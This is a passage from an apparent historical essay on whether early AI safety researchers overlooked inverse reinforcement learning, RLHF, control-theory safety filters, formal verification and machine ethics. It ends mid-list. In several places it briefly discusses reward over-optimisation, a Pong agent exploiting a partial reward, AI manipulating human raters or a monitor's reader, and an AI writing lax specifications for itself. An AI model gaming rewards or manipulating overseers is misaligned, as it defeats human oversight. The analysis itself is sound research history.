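where the sums run over all possible next states. In words, no other action leads on average to a better place. The condition consists of inequalities, and a set of inequalities usually has a whole region of solutions. One solution is always a reward of zero everywhere, because then both sides are zero and any behaviour is as good as any other.

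For example, suppose a driver can get to work in 10 minutes on a smooth road or 6 on a bumpy one. She dislikes each minute of driving by an amount *c* and the bumps by a further *b*. If she takes the smooth road, then 10*c* is at most 6*c* + *b*, so *b* is at least 4*c*. The next week, roadworks lengthen the smooth route to 14 minutes and she switches to the bumpy one, so *b* is at most 8*c*. An observer can now infer that she dislikes the bumps as much as 4 to 8 extra minutes of driving, but can't determine *b* or *c*. If *c* is 1, *b* could be 5 or 7, and if *c* is 10, *b* could be 50. Her choices are also consistent with both being zero, which would mean she is indifferent between the routes.

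These answers all fit what she has done so far, but they lead to different choices on the day when the smooth road takes 12 minutes. She should take the bumpy road if *b* is 5, because it then counts as 11 minutes, but not if *b* is 7, because it then counts as 13. The ambiguity is harmless while the program only has to copy her in familiar conditions, but it matters once conditions change.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue. They proposed choosing the reward function that made the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the choice is not based on what the driver cares about. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for agents whose choices are partly random, observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward. The roadworks changed the driver's environment,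 which ruled out some of the possible rewards.

Another solution is to avoid identifying the reward at all. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example and assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the driver spends on average 9 minutes a day on the road and crosses bumps on one day in four. A program that matches those averages gets the same average reward as she does, whatever her weights are. The program therefore does not need to know the weights, although somebody still has to supply the list of features. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ge lists simulated highway driving and four-legged walking among the problems that the method helped to solve.

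Yudkowsky's objection applies to the list. Suppose the driver avoids the bumpy road because it passes a school, and nobody thought to include schools. The program will attribute her choice to the bumps and won't avoid schools on smooth roads. More observations of the same two roads wouldn't correct this, nor would better mathematics, because schools and bumps always occur together in the data.

By 2013, existing research already addressed a recognisable part of the Friendly AI problem: how a machine can find out what a person wants without being told. Ng and Russell had other reasons for pursuing it, which were to let programs learn skills from experts and to help scientists discover what natural systems optimise. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes about a decade of interest from AI, machine learning, psychology and control theory, so the field was not obscure.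 Differences in vocabulary may partly explain why a reader of one literature could miss another. Control engineers write "performance index" where reinforcement learning researchers write "reward function" and where Yudkowsky, following economists, said "utility function".

The match was only partial even with a perfect list of features, because the method needs a correct theory of how a person's goals lead to actions. Steinhardt and Evans examined this requirement in a later essay, after Russell had begun to recommend inverse reinforcement learning as a way for AI to learn human values. They simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and writes it on the last one. After six days, a program that modeled her as rational apart from random noise gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper, while a program that allowed for procrastination never did.

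False beliefs cause the same problem. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes he knew the opening hours will infer that he wanted a walk. Long plans are even harder to interpret. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something on day 100, a program that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time.

Obermayer and Muckler had run into a version of this when they got negative weights, and they suspected their assumptions about the operator before they suspected the operator. Their report was 48 years old when Yudkowsky asked who was working on the problem. It would have shown him an early attempt and one way such attempts fail, though it would not have given him a solution.

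### From human ratings to language models

In the 2013 conversation, Amodei suggested instead that an AI might keep explaining its output to people and use their reactions to stay close to human values. Yudkowsky's answer to plans that relied on humans in the loop was "You're doomed, it will manipulate you". He argued that an AI learning what people approve of also learns what fools them into approving.

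Researchers were already training programs on human reactions. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a method for teaching a program through human ratings. According to *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), a person watches the program act and gives positive or negative signals in real time. People take a moment to react, so TAMER estimates how far back each signal refers. It then fits a model that predicts the person's rating of any action in any situation. In the original version, the program chose the actions with the best predicted rating. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts the TAMER paper among the first whose approach resembles the one AI companies use today.

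The main source of the present method is a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, on which Amodei was the last author. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced ratings with comparisons, because they found that people compare two things more consistently than they score one. Their system repeats three steps, all running at the same time:

1. The program acts, and tries to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
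2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which is better.
3. A neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit the comparisons made so far.

The network turns its predictions into a probability that the person will prefer clip 1:

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If they are 3 and 2, the predicted chance that the person chooses clip 1 is about 73%. If people choose clip 2 more than about 27% of the time, training narrows the gap between the totals or reverses their order. Totals of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to a standard average and spread, for much the same reason that Obermayer and Muckler had set *R* to 1.

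With 700 comparisons from people, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward. Its results on Atari games were less consistent. In the best-known demonstration, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. This didn't require a formula for a good backflip, and it isn't clear how anyone would write one.

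Christiano and colleagues wrote in the paper that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and others, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. All three papers appeared within two years of the 2013 conversation. Christiano and colleagues also cited Ng and Russell's paper and TAMER, and they took the probability formula from a 1952 statistical model. They did not cite Kalman, or Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper. In the introduction, they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one of three sources for the worry that an AI's objectives may differ from human values. Some of the motivation for this work came from the early AI safety community, but most of the method came from other fields.

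Christiano and colleagues added scale. Akrour's group had relied on hand-coded features, which Yudkowsky had also objected to in the driving example. The 2017 system instead played Atari games using features it formed itself from the images on the screen. This came less than four years after Yudkowsky had said he would be very impressed by a program that could form its own feature for slipperiness.

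Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, Lambert writes, and OpenAI then used it for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and for ChatGPT. In the basic version, developers train a model to answer questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is now one part of a longer training process. Much of the recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code.

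Yudkowsky's other objection has held up better than the one about features. A reward model predicts what people will approve of, which is not always what is good for them. Lambert describes some over-optimisation as inevitable, meaning that if a model is pushed hard enough towards a high score, its answers get worse while the score keeps rising. Christiano and colleagues saw a simple case in the game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The program was maximising a reward that only partly matched people's wishes, without manipulating anyone.

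The history is evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast that nobody would be working on the problem in 30 years, but weaker evidence that the world would have solved it without people like him. Amodei had spent part of 2013 arguing with him about AI risk, and Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, was then working on mathematical logic for MIRI. Perhaps Akrour's or Wilson's group would have scaled the method up anyway, since companies needed a way to train systems on goals that nobody could write down. The history suggests that useful parallel work existed, that Yudkowsky did not know about some of it, and that people who took both his worry and that work seriously got further than either group had alone.

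### Guarantees that a machine will stay safe

Besides methods for inferring goals, control theory offered mathematics for showing that a machine will not do certain things, whatever its goals. Engineers have to show this for aircraft and power stations, and they had developed the mathematics long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

The oldest tool comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who in 1892 found a way to prove, without solving a system's equations of motion, that the system will settle down. The proof needs a function *V* of the system's state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. *V* is like the height of a ball in a bowl with friction. If the ball can only go down, it must end up at the bottom.

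For the operator in the earlier example, with *a* at 1 and *K* at 2, the error obeys dx/dt = −x − 2x = −3x. The function V = x² is zero only when there is no error. Its rate of change is 2x × (−3x) = −6x², which is negative for every error except zero, so the error must die away. An aircraft that starts 10 metres off course will be about half a metre off after one second. This equation can be solved directly, but the same argument works for systems whose equations nobody can solve. Obermayer and Muckler also connected stability to goals, pointing out that under suitable conditions the performance index is itself a Lyapunov function, so a controller that optimises it is certain to be stable.

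A system can settle down eventually and still hit something on the way. To rule that out, engineers require more than that the system has not crashed so far. They look for a safe set, a collection of states in which the controller can keep the system forever, starting from any state in the set.

Consider a car that is driving towards a wall at speed *v*, at a distance *d*, with brakes that slow it by *b* metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the safe set contains exactly the states in which

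d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and with *b* at 5, the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from the wall, it is inside the safe set with 10 metres to spare. At 30 metres, all its instruments may look normal, but it is outside the safe set because even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

Reachability analysis finds such sets when no simple formula exists. It starts from the states that count as failure, here a car still moving when it reaches the wall, and works backwards to find every earlier state from which no action can prevent failure; the remaining states are safe. If another vehicle is involved, the calculation treats it as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. Claire Tomlin, John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry used methods of this kind in the late 1990s to work out manoeuvres that keep aircraft apart.

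Once engineers have a safe set, they can place a filter between a learning program and the machine it controls. The filter passes on the program's commands as long as they keep the next state in the safe set, and overrides them otherwise. Suppose the car is 43 metres from the wall, the program's command is to hold a speed of 20 metres per second, and the filter checks every tenth of a second. One more step at that speed brings the car to 41 metres, and the filter allows it. Another would bring it to 39, which is outside the safe set, so the filter brakes instead. The guarantee holds even if the program is a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof covers the filter and the brakes and does not depend on how the program works.

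This resembles a design that Yudkowsky described in the 2013 conversation, in which some parts of an AI need great rigour so that it doesn't matter where the other parts get their suggestions. Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI with autopilot software in the same conversation. MIRI therefore knew that engineers obtain guarantees of this general sort, but the comparison does not show that anyone there had read about reachable sets.

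Reinforcement learning researchers had also taken up the problem. A program that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and some of them can damage the robot it controls. In 2015 Javier García and Fernando Fernández published *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 44-page review of methods that others had proposed since the early 1990s. They divided the methods into two families. Some change what the program optimises, for example by making it prepare for the worst case or by forbidding policies that exceed a limit on risk. Others keep the goal and change how the program explores, using a teacher's advice or demonstrations to keep it away from danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) acknowledged a sizable body of prior work on safe exploration, but said that much less existed on side effects and on programs that exploit loopholes in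 their reward.

### What the guarantees depend on

This work counts against the claim that nobody worked on keeping machines safe. But it may not have addressed the early AI safety community's problem, because the proofs rely on things that engineers have for cars and would not have for a superintelligent AI.

One of these is an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. The safe set for the car depends on the brakes:

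| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance, dry road (b = 5) | Stopping distance, wet road (b = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 | 10 m | 20 m |
| 15 | 22.5 m | 45 m |
| 20 | 40 m | 80 m |

A filter designed for a dry road lets the car travel at 20 metres per second until it is about 40 metres from the wall. If the road is wet, a car that starts braking there will hit the wall at about 14 metres per second, even though the proof is correct for a dry road. Engineers can plan for the worst plausible road by making the car drive more slowly, but only if they know roughly how bad the road can get. A machine that rewrites itself is much harder to plan for because it may change the brakes, the filter or the program that checks them.

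The proofs also need someone to define which states are unsafe. This is easy for a car hitting a wall but hard for an AI harming people's interests, and the early AI safety community considered that difficulty central to its problem. Finally, the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. If a computer divides each variable into 100 steps, a system with two variables has 10,000 states to check, and one with six has a trillion. The position and velocity of a single drone already take six variables.

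A safety researcher who knew this literature in 2013 could reasonably have decided that it did not solve Friendly AI, which would have been a case of *found but discounted*. Ignoring the literature would have been harder to justify, because it contained precise versions of ideas that the safety community was discussing informally, such as the difference between a system that has behaved well so far and one that can be kept from behaving badly.

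Recent methods have looser requirements because they learn what engineers used to supply. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, a failure that is easy to recognise but very hard to define in terms of positions and speeds. They trained one network to predict from camera images how the scene would develop, and another to recognise a spill. They then ran an approximate reachability analysis on the networks' internal description of the scene.

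Ravi Pandya and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025). The usual safeguard checks each of a model's outputs and blocks the bad ones, but blocking an action can also be dangerous. If a driving assistant refuses to act at 20 metres per second, the car keeps moving. Their filter estimates where each action will lead and replaces risky actions with safer ones. In simulated driving and online commerce, it steered language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy.

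These systems no longer need a hand-written model or a formula that defines failure, and those two requirements were the strongest reasons for setting control theory aside. But they lose some of the certainty that made control theory attractive. A car's stopping distance follows from the laws of motion, whereas a learned filter is only as reliable as its predictions, which may fail in situations its training data did not cover.

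## Formal verification: a field the community knew and discounted

In formal verification, computer scientists prove properties of the program that runs a machine, as control engineers do for the machine's motion. They write a specification, which states exactly what the program must and must not do, and then prove that the program meets it. The proof applies to every case their mathematics covers, not only the cases somebody has tested.

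Anyone who feared an AI that might make a million changes to its own code had good reason to look at formal verification. In 2013 and 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, interviewed some of the field's leading researchers. He was hopeful about parts of it, but MIRI put its effort elsewhere. Ignorance cannot explain that choice, at least in those years, so it should be judged on whether his reasons were good.

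### A proof about two small machines

An example from the US Naval Research Laboratory shows how such a proof works. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, imagined rovers that gather data on another planet and pass it to a lander, which sends it to Earth. In a simpler version with one rover, the rover is always either collecting or delivering, and the lander is always either listening or transmitting. Taking in new data during a transmission would cause trouble, so the specification is that the rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. The machines follow these rules:

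- They start with the rover collecting and the lander listening, and only one of them changes at a time.
- The rover may start delivering only if the lander is listening.
- The lander may start transmitting only if the rover is collecting.
- The rover may go back to collecting, and the lander to listening, at any time.

| Rover | Lander | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| collecting | listening | rover starts delivering, or lander starts transmitting |
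| delivering | listening | rover goes back to collecting |
| collecting | transmitting | lander goes back to listening |
| delivering | transmitting | (forbidden) |

The machines start in the first row, and every step from the first three rows leads to another of those three, so they never reach the fourth, however long they run. This is a complete proof, and it doesn't require predicting what the rover will be doing at a given moment.

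A program called a model checker does this kind of search automatically. Two machines with two states each can be in only four combinations of states, but three machines with 45 states each can be in 91,125. When there are too many states to search, researchers write a mathematical argument instead and have a computer check every step.

This proof is correct but can still mislead, because it assumes that only one machine changes state at a time. If both can change at the same instant, the rover may see that the lander is listening just as the lander sees that the rover is collecting, and both will go ahead. The specification also doesn't require the data to arrive, so a rover that never delivers anything satisfies it.

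### What researchers had verified by 2014

The best-known proof of the period covers seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to hardware and keeps programs apart. Gerwin Klein's team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed the proof in 2009. Klein told MIRI that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million in Linux. The team first proved that the code correctly implements a simpler description of the kernel. Years later, they used that description alone to prove that the kernel protects data from unauthorised changes, with a twentieth of the effort of the first proof.

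André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University built a tool called KeYmaera for hybrid systems, in which a computer's step-by-step decisions act on something that moves continuously, such as a train. In MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, he recalled a model of the European Train Control System in which somebody had used a few simulations to choose the point where a train starts to brake. When the train went only a little faster, it crashed. With KeYmaera, engineers can work out how the braking point must depend on speed and other quantities, and prove that trains that respect that condition never collide.

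KeYmaera also exposed two subtle flaws in the controllers of a robot for skull-base surgery. The robot's developers had followed best practice for safety-critical systems and had already examined the controllers closely. When MIRI spoke to Platzer, his group was analysing ACAS X, the next American system for preventing aircraft collisions. Its designers had used optimisation to build it, and Platzer had seen an "optimal" interim version that he thought nobody would want. "No collisions" is easy to state, but the designers also had to decide how pilots respond and how many unnecessary manoeuvres are acceptable.

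### Provably safe agents before the safety community

These projects dealt with programs whose behavior the designers had decided in advance. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), Weld and Etzioni asked for guarantees about agents that make their own plans, six years before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to free some disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files.

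Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of standing instruction. A "dont-disturb" instruction specifies a condition that no action may make false, such as "every file either still exists or is on the backup tape", even if the user orders otherwise. A "restore" instruction has lower priority than the user's orders. It specifies a condition that the agent may break while it works but should restore afterwards, for example by compressing files again after reading them.

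The agent applies the first kind during planning, checking whether any effect of an action would break a condition before adding that action to its plan. Deleting a paper that is not on the tape would break one. The agent can then copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free the space. If it finds none, it refuses the order.

Formally, a condition that holds at the start must still hold after every action. The agent is therefore not responsible for damage that was already there when it arrived. No set of "dont-disturb" instructions can contradict itself, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all.

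This is an early treatment of side effects, a subject on which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* found comparatively little prior work 22 years later. But it relied on the strong assumptions that the agent knew everything relevant about its world, that nothing else could change that world, and that every action had predictable results. Weld and Etzioni listed as open questions how to formalise harm, how to drop these assumptions, and how to decide how much harm is acceptable in achieving a goal.

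Diana Gordon took up the call for agents that learn. Learning was a problem for verification because a proof about an agent's original plan may not hold for the plan it has a week later. Her method has four steps:

1. Describe the agent's plan as a machine with a finite number of states, like the rover's, and verify it before the agent goes into use.
2. Let the agent change its plan as it learns.
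3. Verify the plan again after every change.
4. If the check fails, try a different change or repair the plan.

The third step can be slow, so Gordon looked for changes that need no new check. Removing an action is always safe for the kinds of property she studied. If the lander's transmitter breaks and the agent deletes "transmit" from its options, every sequence of actions it can still take was possible before, so the original proof covers it.

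Adding an option can introduce a violation, but sometimes checking only the new part is enough. Suppose the rover learns to save time by delivering without first looking at the lander. This adds one step, from the third row of the table to the forbidden fourth row, and checking that step alone will catch the violation.

Gordon measured how much time her quick test saved on randomly generated groups of three machines. In the slowest case, a full recheck took 48 minutes on average, while the quick test took about six millionths of a second. The quick test never approved a harmful change, but with machines of that size it rejected a harmless one in half of the trials. She thought this was acceptable because an agent could try something else. At 48 minutes each, rechecking the million changes that MIRI's researchers worried about would take about 91 years. The quick test would take six seconds,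 if every change were of a kind it can handle.

Ten years before Yudkowsky and colleagues' 2010 paper on Friendly AI, Gordon worked on a severely limited version of its stability requirement, with a precise method and measured results. Her agents changed their plans one step at a time, using a fixed list of operations. They could not change the checker or the properties that people had written for them.

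Few others seem to have done similar work. In 2000 Gordon found very little research on verifying systems that change, and the two notable exceptions she named, both from 1994, were about rechecking software after a person edits it. MIRI eventually found Gordon, who by 2014 was publishing as Diana Spears, and included her in its series of interviews.

### What MIRI asked the verification researchers

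The series covered a good part of the field. Besides Klein, Platzer and Spears, MIRI interviewed Kathleen Fisher, who managed research on high-assurance systems at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Aaron Tomb of the software company Galois. According to Galois' *Crowd-sourcing Software Verification*, Tomb described a DARPA programme that enlisted the public in verifying software.

Muehlhauser already had a view. In *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, he set out the common opinion that engineers can verify a system more thoroughly if they can see how it works, and that many of AI's most useful methods are among the least transparent. He mostly asked the researchers whether their methods would scale to larger and more autonomous systems, and whether a proof could include probabilities.

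Muehlhauser also asked Emil Vassev, who worked on self-adapting systems at the University of Limerick, what a specification can express. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Vassev answered that researchers could formalise nearly anything they could measure, quantify or describe as a function, but not yet ethics, feelings or human behaviour. When Muehlhauser asked about a self-driving car that should never injure a pedestrian, Vassev suggested listing the critical situations and writing a rule for each, such as slowing to 20 miles per hour near a school, or turning off the engine if the brakes fail close to pedestrians.

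A list like this protects only the pedestrians its writers thought of. Platzer's experience suggests that a proof can sometimes do better. His group verified a controller for a ground robot, and the robot avoided narrow doorways, which frustrated his colleagues. They thought the controller was too cautious until Platzer realised that it was right, because a person could come quickly round the corner from where the robot could not see. Nobody had programmed anything about doorways or corners. The behaviour followed from two statements in the model, that obstacles may move anywhere and that the robot must not hit them. Another controller, built without verification, collided with obstacles that came from behind corners.

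Klein was less encouraging about the systems that concerned MIRI most. If a system's behaviour is truly unexpected, he said, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". This is too strong as a general claim. The proof about the rover doesn't depend on predicting its behaviour, and neither does a design Klein himself recommended, in which a simple, verified controller overrides a complex one, much as safety filters do in control theory. His argument does apply where nobody can state the safe limits beforehand. A superintelligent machine, for example, might cause harm in a way that its designers left out of their model.

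These conversations show what MIRI knew from 2013 onwards. They are poor evidence about the community's first dozen years, when its members may have known much less.

### Muehlhauser's reasons for discounting the work

MIRI (2014) published the Klein interview on 11 February, along with notes from a conversation three weeks earlier between Muehlhauser and Jacob Steinhardt, who had told Yudkowsky about inverse reinforcement learning. The notes paraphrase the conversation, so they may not give either man's exact words.

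Muehlhauser was considering presenting MIRI's work as research on "trustworthy autonomous programs". According to MIRI (2014), he thought this might steer people towards program analysis, which checks what a program does, and program synthesis, which generates a program from a specification. He thought both were valuable, but said they were "already getting way more investment" than work aimed explicitly at Friendly AI.

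This was a neglectedness argument, and its factual premise was surely right. He didn't mean verification was irrelevant. In the same conversation, he said that program synthesis might be even more likely to be useful than MIRI's decision theory work, though he wasn't sure, and Steinhardt shared that intuition. MIRI preferred to work out what an advanced AI should be required to do, partly because that area looked less crowded.

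The argument is flawed because he counted verification as a single field. Most investment in verification went into chips, operating systems and vehicles. Someone trying to verify agents that learn would have had far less competition, at least in 2000, when Gordon surveyed the subject. By 2014 there was some official interest. Notes of a conversation with Stuart Russell, published by Open Philanthropy (2014), mention a new US Air Force programme on testing and verifying autonomous systems, but describe its focus as probably narrower than the risks from powerful AI. MIRI had already interviewed people who could have pointed out gaps of this kind.

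Later in the conversation, Muehlhauser made a more radical claim, based on MIRI's research workshops. He had noticed that people chose different parts of a problem depending on whether they wanted to solve it for Friendly AI or for a mathematics journal. People who weren't trying to solve it for Friendly AI could work all day on something very close to MIRI's interests and still produce nothing of "discernable value to FAI theory". He said that by far the most new progress had come from people who explicitly had Friendly AI in mind.

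He was talking about logic and decision theory, not verification. Steinhardt replied that the difficulty would be smaller for program synthesis, because more people could see its relevance to AI safety.

Even so, the claim is partly right. Gordon's checker is outside the agent, so learning cannot change it. A machine that redesigns itself completely has to replace its checker too, and so must decide whether to trust proofs that its successor will produce. This is difficult because a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies, roughly, that a sufficiently strong, consistent proof system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. MIRI's researchers worked on this difficulty, which a map of safety research from the Future of Life Institute lists as the "Löbian obstacle". An engineer who wants safe rovers never encounters it, and a logician may know the theorem well without ever asking how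 a machine should choose its successor.

But Muehlhauser's own plans count against the claim. He told Steinhardt that a future AI might have a small, rigorously verified core that made its decisions, while vision, movement and much of the planning ran on unverified software. His model was seL4, a verified kernel with unverified drivers running on top, and he hoped that within a couple of decades researchers could verify something a few orders of magnitude larger. MIRI's director thus got his clearest picture of how to get strong guarantees for a Friendly AI from a system that Klein's team had built for other purposes.

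The evidence from the workshops is also partly circular. MIRI defined Friendly AI theory and judged what advanced it, so people who shared MIRI's view of the problem were bound to score best. Their advantage may also have come from knowing exactly which question to answer, and other researchers could learn that without sharing their motive. Steinhardt thought researchers in program analysis would be especially interested if MIRI could offer a good measure of progress, because people tend to work on what they can evaluate. A precise problem statement might have recruited people whom an argument about superintelligence did not.

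### Nobody can write the specification

Another reason to doubt that verification could make an advanced AI safe was that proving a system is aligned requires a mathematical definition of "aligned."

Verification researchers understood this well. Platzer distinguished verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that people in program analysis were already fairly good at proving that a program meets formal requirements, but that it was much harder to find requirements that match what people want. He said few worked on the harder problem because they knew how difficult it was and saw no good approach, but he thought they would be delighted by progress.

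He still held this opinion a year and a half later. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), he explained that computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level requirements, for example that a number stays within a range or that a program cannot read forbidden information. Even these requirements could fail in practice, because an attacker can sometimes learn a secret from a "side channel" that the specification doesn't mention, such as the time a program takes to run. Steinhardt expected such gaps to widen as systems became more complicated and interacted more with the outside world.

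The belief that almost nobody was working on this part of the problem had good support. That support came from someone who knew the neighbouring field and disagreed with MIRI about much else, including whether anyone needed to prove that AI systems were safe.

The objection is weaker as a reason to set verification aside, because MIRI's alternatives also needed a specification of the AI's goals that nobody had. An AI with a perfect decision theory still needs goals, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that a verified core would not settle what values the AI should have. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, only moves the difficulty to the theory of how goals lead to behaviour.

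Partial specifications can also be useful. The rule "Never delete a file that is not on tape" falls far short of defining harm, but it would have saved the user's papers. A requirement that an AI must not alter the program that monitors it is also partial, but engineers can state it fairly precisely, and it is useful whatever the AI values. Its usefulness depends on whether the AI can get what it wants in a way the requirement doesn't cover, such as persuading the person who reads the monitor's reports.

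The community's later research plans did include formal verification. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* lists it among its short-term priorities. The Future of Life Institute's map has separate entries for verifying ordinary software, systems like Platzer's, machine learning components and an AI's "recursive self-improvement".

### Proofs and AI in 2025 and 2026

Today's most capable AI systems are much harder to verify than anything Klein or Platzer worked on. Klein advised against "post-mortem verification", which means trying to prove things about code that wasn't designed to be verified. A large neural network is an extreme case, because training adjusts its billions of numbers without producing a design that a person could read.

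Testing is no substitute where failures must be very rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million hours, a tester would have to watch it run without a failure for about three million hours, or more than 340 years. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a report for DARPA revised in June 2025, also judges testing insufficient on its own for systems that pose significant risks. Muehlhauser had already discussed John Rushby's work with both Klein and Platzer, and Steinhardt had recommended Rushby to Open Philanthropy in 2015.

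Some researchers now aim for what they call guaranteed safe AI. Their designs combine a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of what must not happen there, and a verifier that accepts the AI's proposals only with a proof, or at least a calculated bound on the risk. This resembles Weld and Etzioni's planner, but a far more capable AI makes the proposals. David Dalrymple directed a British government programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI. StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening*, a summary of a podcast interview with him, gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The money has made this approach less neglected than it was in 2014, but the model and the specification are still the difficult parts, as they were for ACAS X.

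The proofs themselves are getting cheaper, because AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks. Klein told MIRI that his group had some early success generating code and proofs automatically from specifications, and that high-assurance systems could become "dramatically cheaper" if this worked on a larger scale. MIRI also interviewed Josef Urban, who was developing AI methods for large bodies of formal mathematics. Steinhardt's 2015 list of relevant projects included Lean, a proof checker that AI systems now use to write mathematics.

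Machine-checked proofs have an unusual advantage when the author is an AI that nobody fully trusts. The checker is a comparatively small program that accepts or rejects each step regardless of who wrote it. An AI with bad intentions can refuse to produce a proof, but a sound checker will reject any invalid proof it submits.

Formal verification will probably benefit the ordinary software around an AI first. According to StationLM's summary, Dalrymple's interview mentions that Amazon's cloud business uses formal verification to keep customers' programs isolated from one another. The same kind of isolation could help confine an AI system. That would be a modest version of Muehlhauser's plan, because the verified software would confine the decision-maker instead of making the decisions.

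Making proofs easier to produce also makes the specification more important. Someone who asks an AI for a verified program may get one that meets a specification the AI wrote itself, and specifications are easiest to meet when they leave things out. A checker would accept the rover that never delivers any data. A person has to notice what is missing, which is easy in the case of a rover.

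## Machine ethics: two groups that read each other and stayed apart

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but somebody still has to decide what the program ought to do. Machine ethicists worked on that decision. They wanted to build machines that make morally acceptable choices, and many also wanted the machine to justify each choice by citing a principle. By 2009, machine ethicists and the Singularity Institute were commenting on each other's work in print, but they mostly carried on separately.

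### Rules, examples and mixtures

Colin Allen, a philosopher who had mostly studied animal minds, was one of the first to treat machine ethics as a technical subject. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalled asking whether a computer could calculate what Kant's or Bentham's ethics requires. He was not an ethicist, so he recruited one, Gary Varner, and they published a paper with Jason Zinser in 2000. The main American association for AI held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. In 2009 Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, published *Moral Machines*, which Wallach described as the first book to map the field.

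Wallach and Allen sorted designs by where the machine's morality comes from. In a top-down design, the programmer writes a chosen theory or set of rules into the machine, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires its behaviour through learning or simulated evolution, somewhat as a child learns what is acceptable. Wallach (2007) counted even an engineer's fine-tuning of a system as bottom-up. A hybrid design combines the two.

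A top-down machine can be very simple. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, pointed out that a program can follow Bentham by computing, for each possible action,

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

where the sum runs over everyone affected and intensity goes from −2 to 2. Suppose a household robot could vacuum now. This would certainly please one resident mildly for a day (1 × 1 × 1 = 1), but it has an 80% chance of making a sick resident miserable for a day (−2 × 1 × 0.8 = −1.6). The total is −0.6, and waiting scores 0, so the robot waits. The arithmetic is trivial once somebody has supplied the numbers. But the theory lets one person suffer whenever others gain enough, and the Andersons looked for a better one.

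Bottom-up work included a small neural network that Marcello Guarini trained on cases of killing and letting die. It gave plausible verdicts on new cases but no reasons, and Guarini concluded that a machine also needs principles. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that household robots should learn from statistics about the whole web, because imitating millions of people might be safer than obeying a few ethicists. Language models later did learn much of their moral vocabulary from the web.

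### A medical adviser that learned from cases

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, presented a hybrid. It advises on one dilemma: a patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice, which the Andersons took from a standard textbook of medical ethics by Beauchamp and Childress: respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and promote the patient's welfare. A stronger duty can override a weaker one, but the textbook gives no procedure for deciding which is stronger. The program had to learn that from examples:

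1. For each of the two actions, a person scores how far it satisfies or violates each duty, from 2 down to −2.
2. The program receives a few cases in which medical ethicists agree on the right action.
3. It searches for a general rule, stated in terms of the scores, that gives the right answer in all of them.
4. The researchers test the rule on further cases and refine it if it fails.

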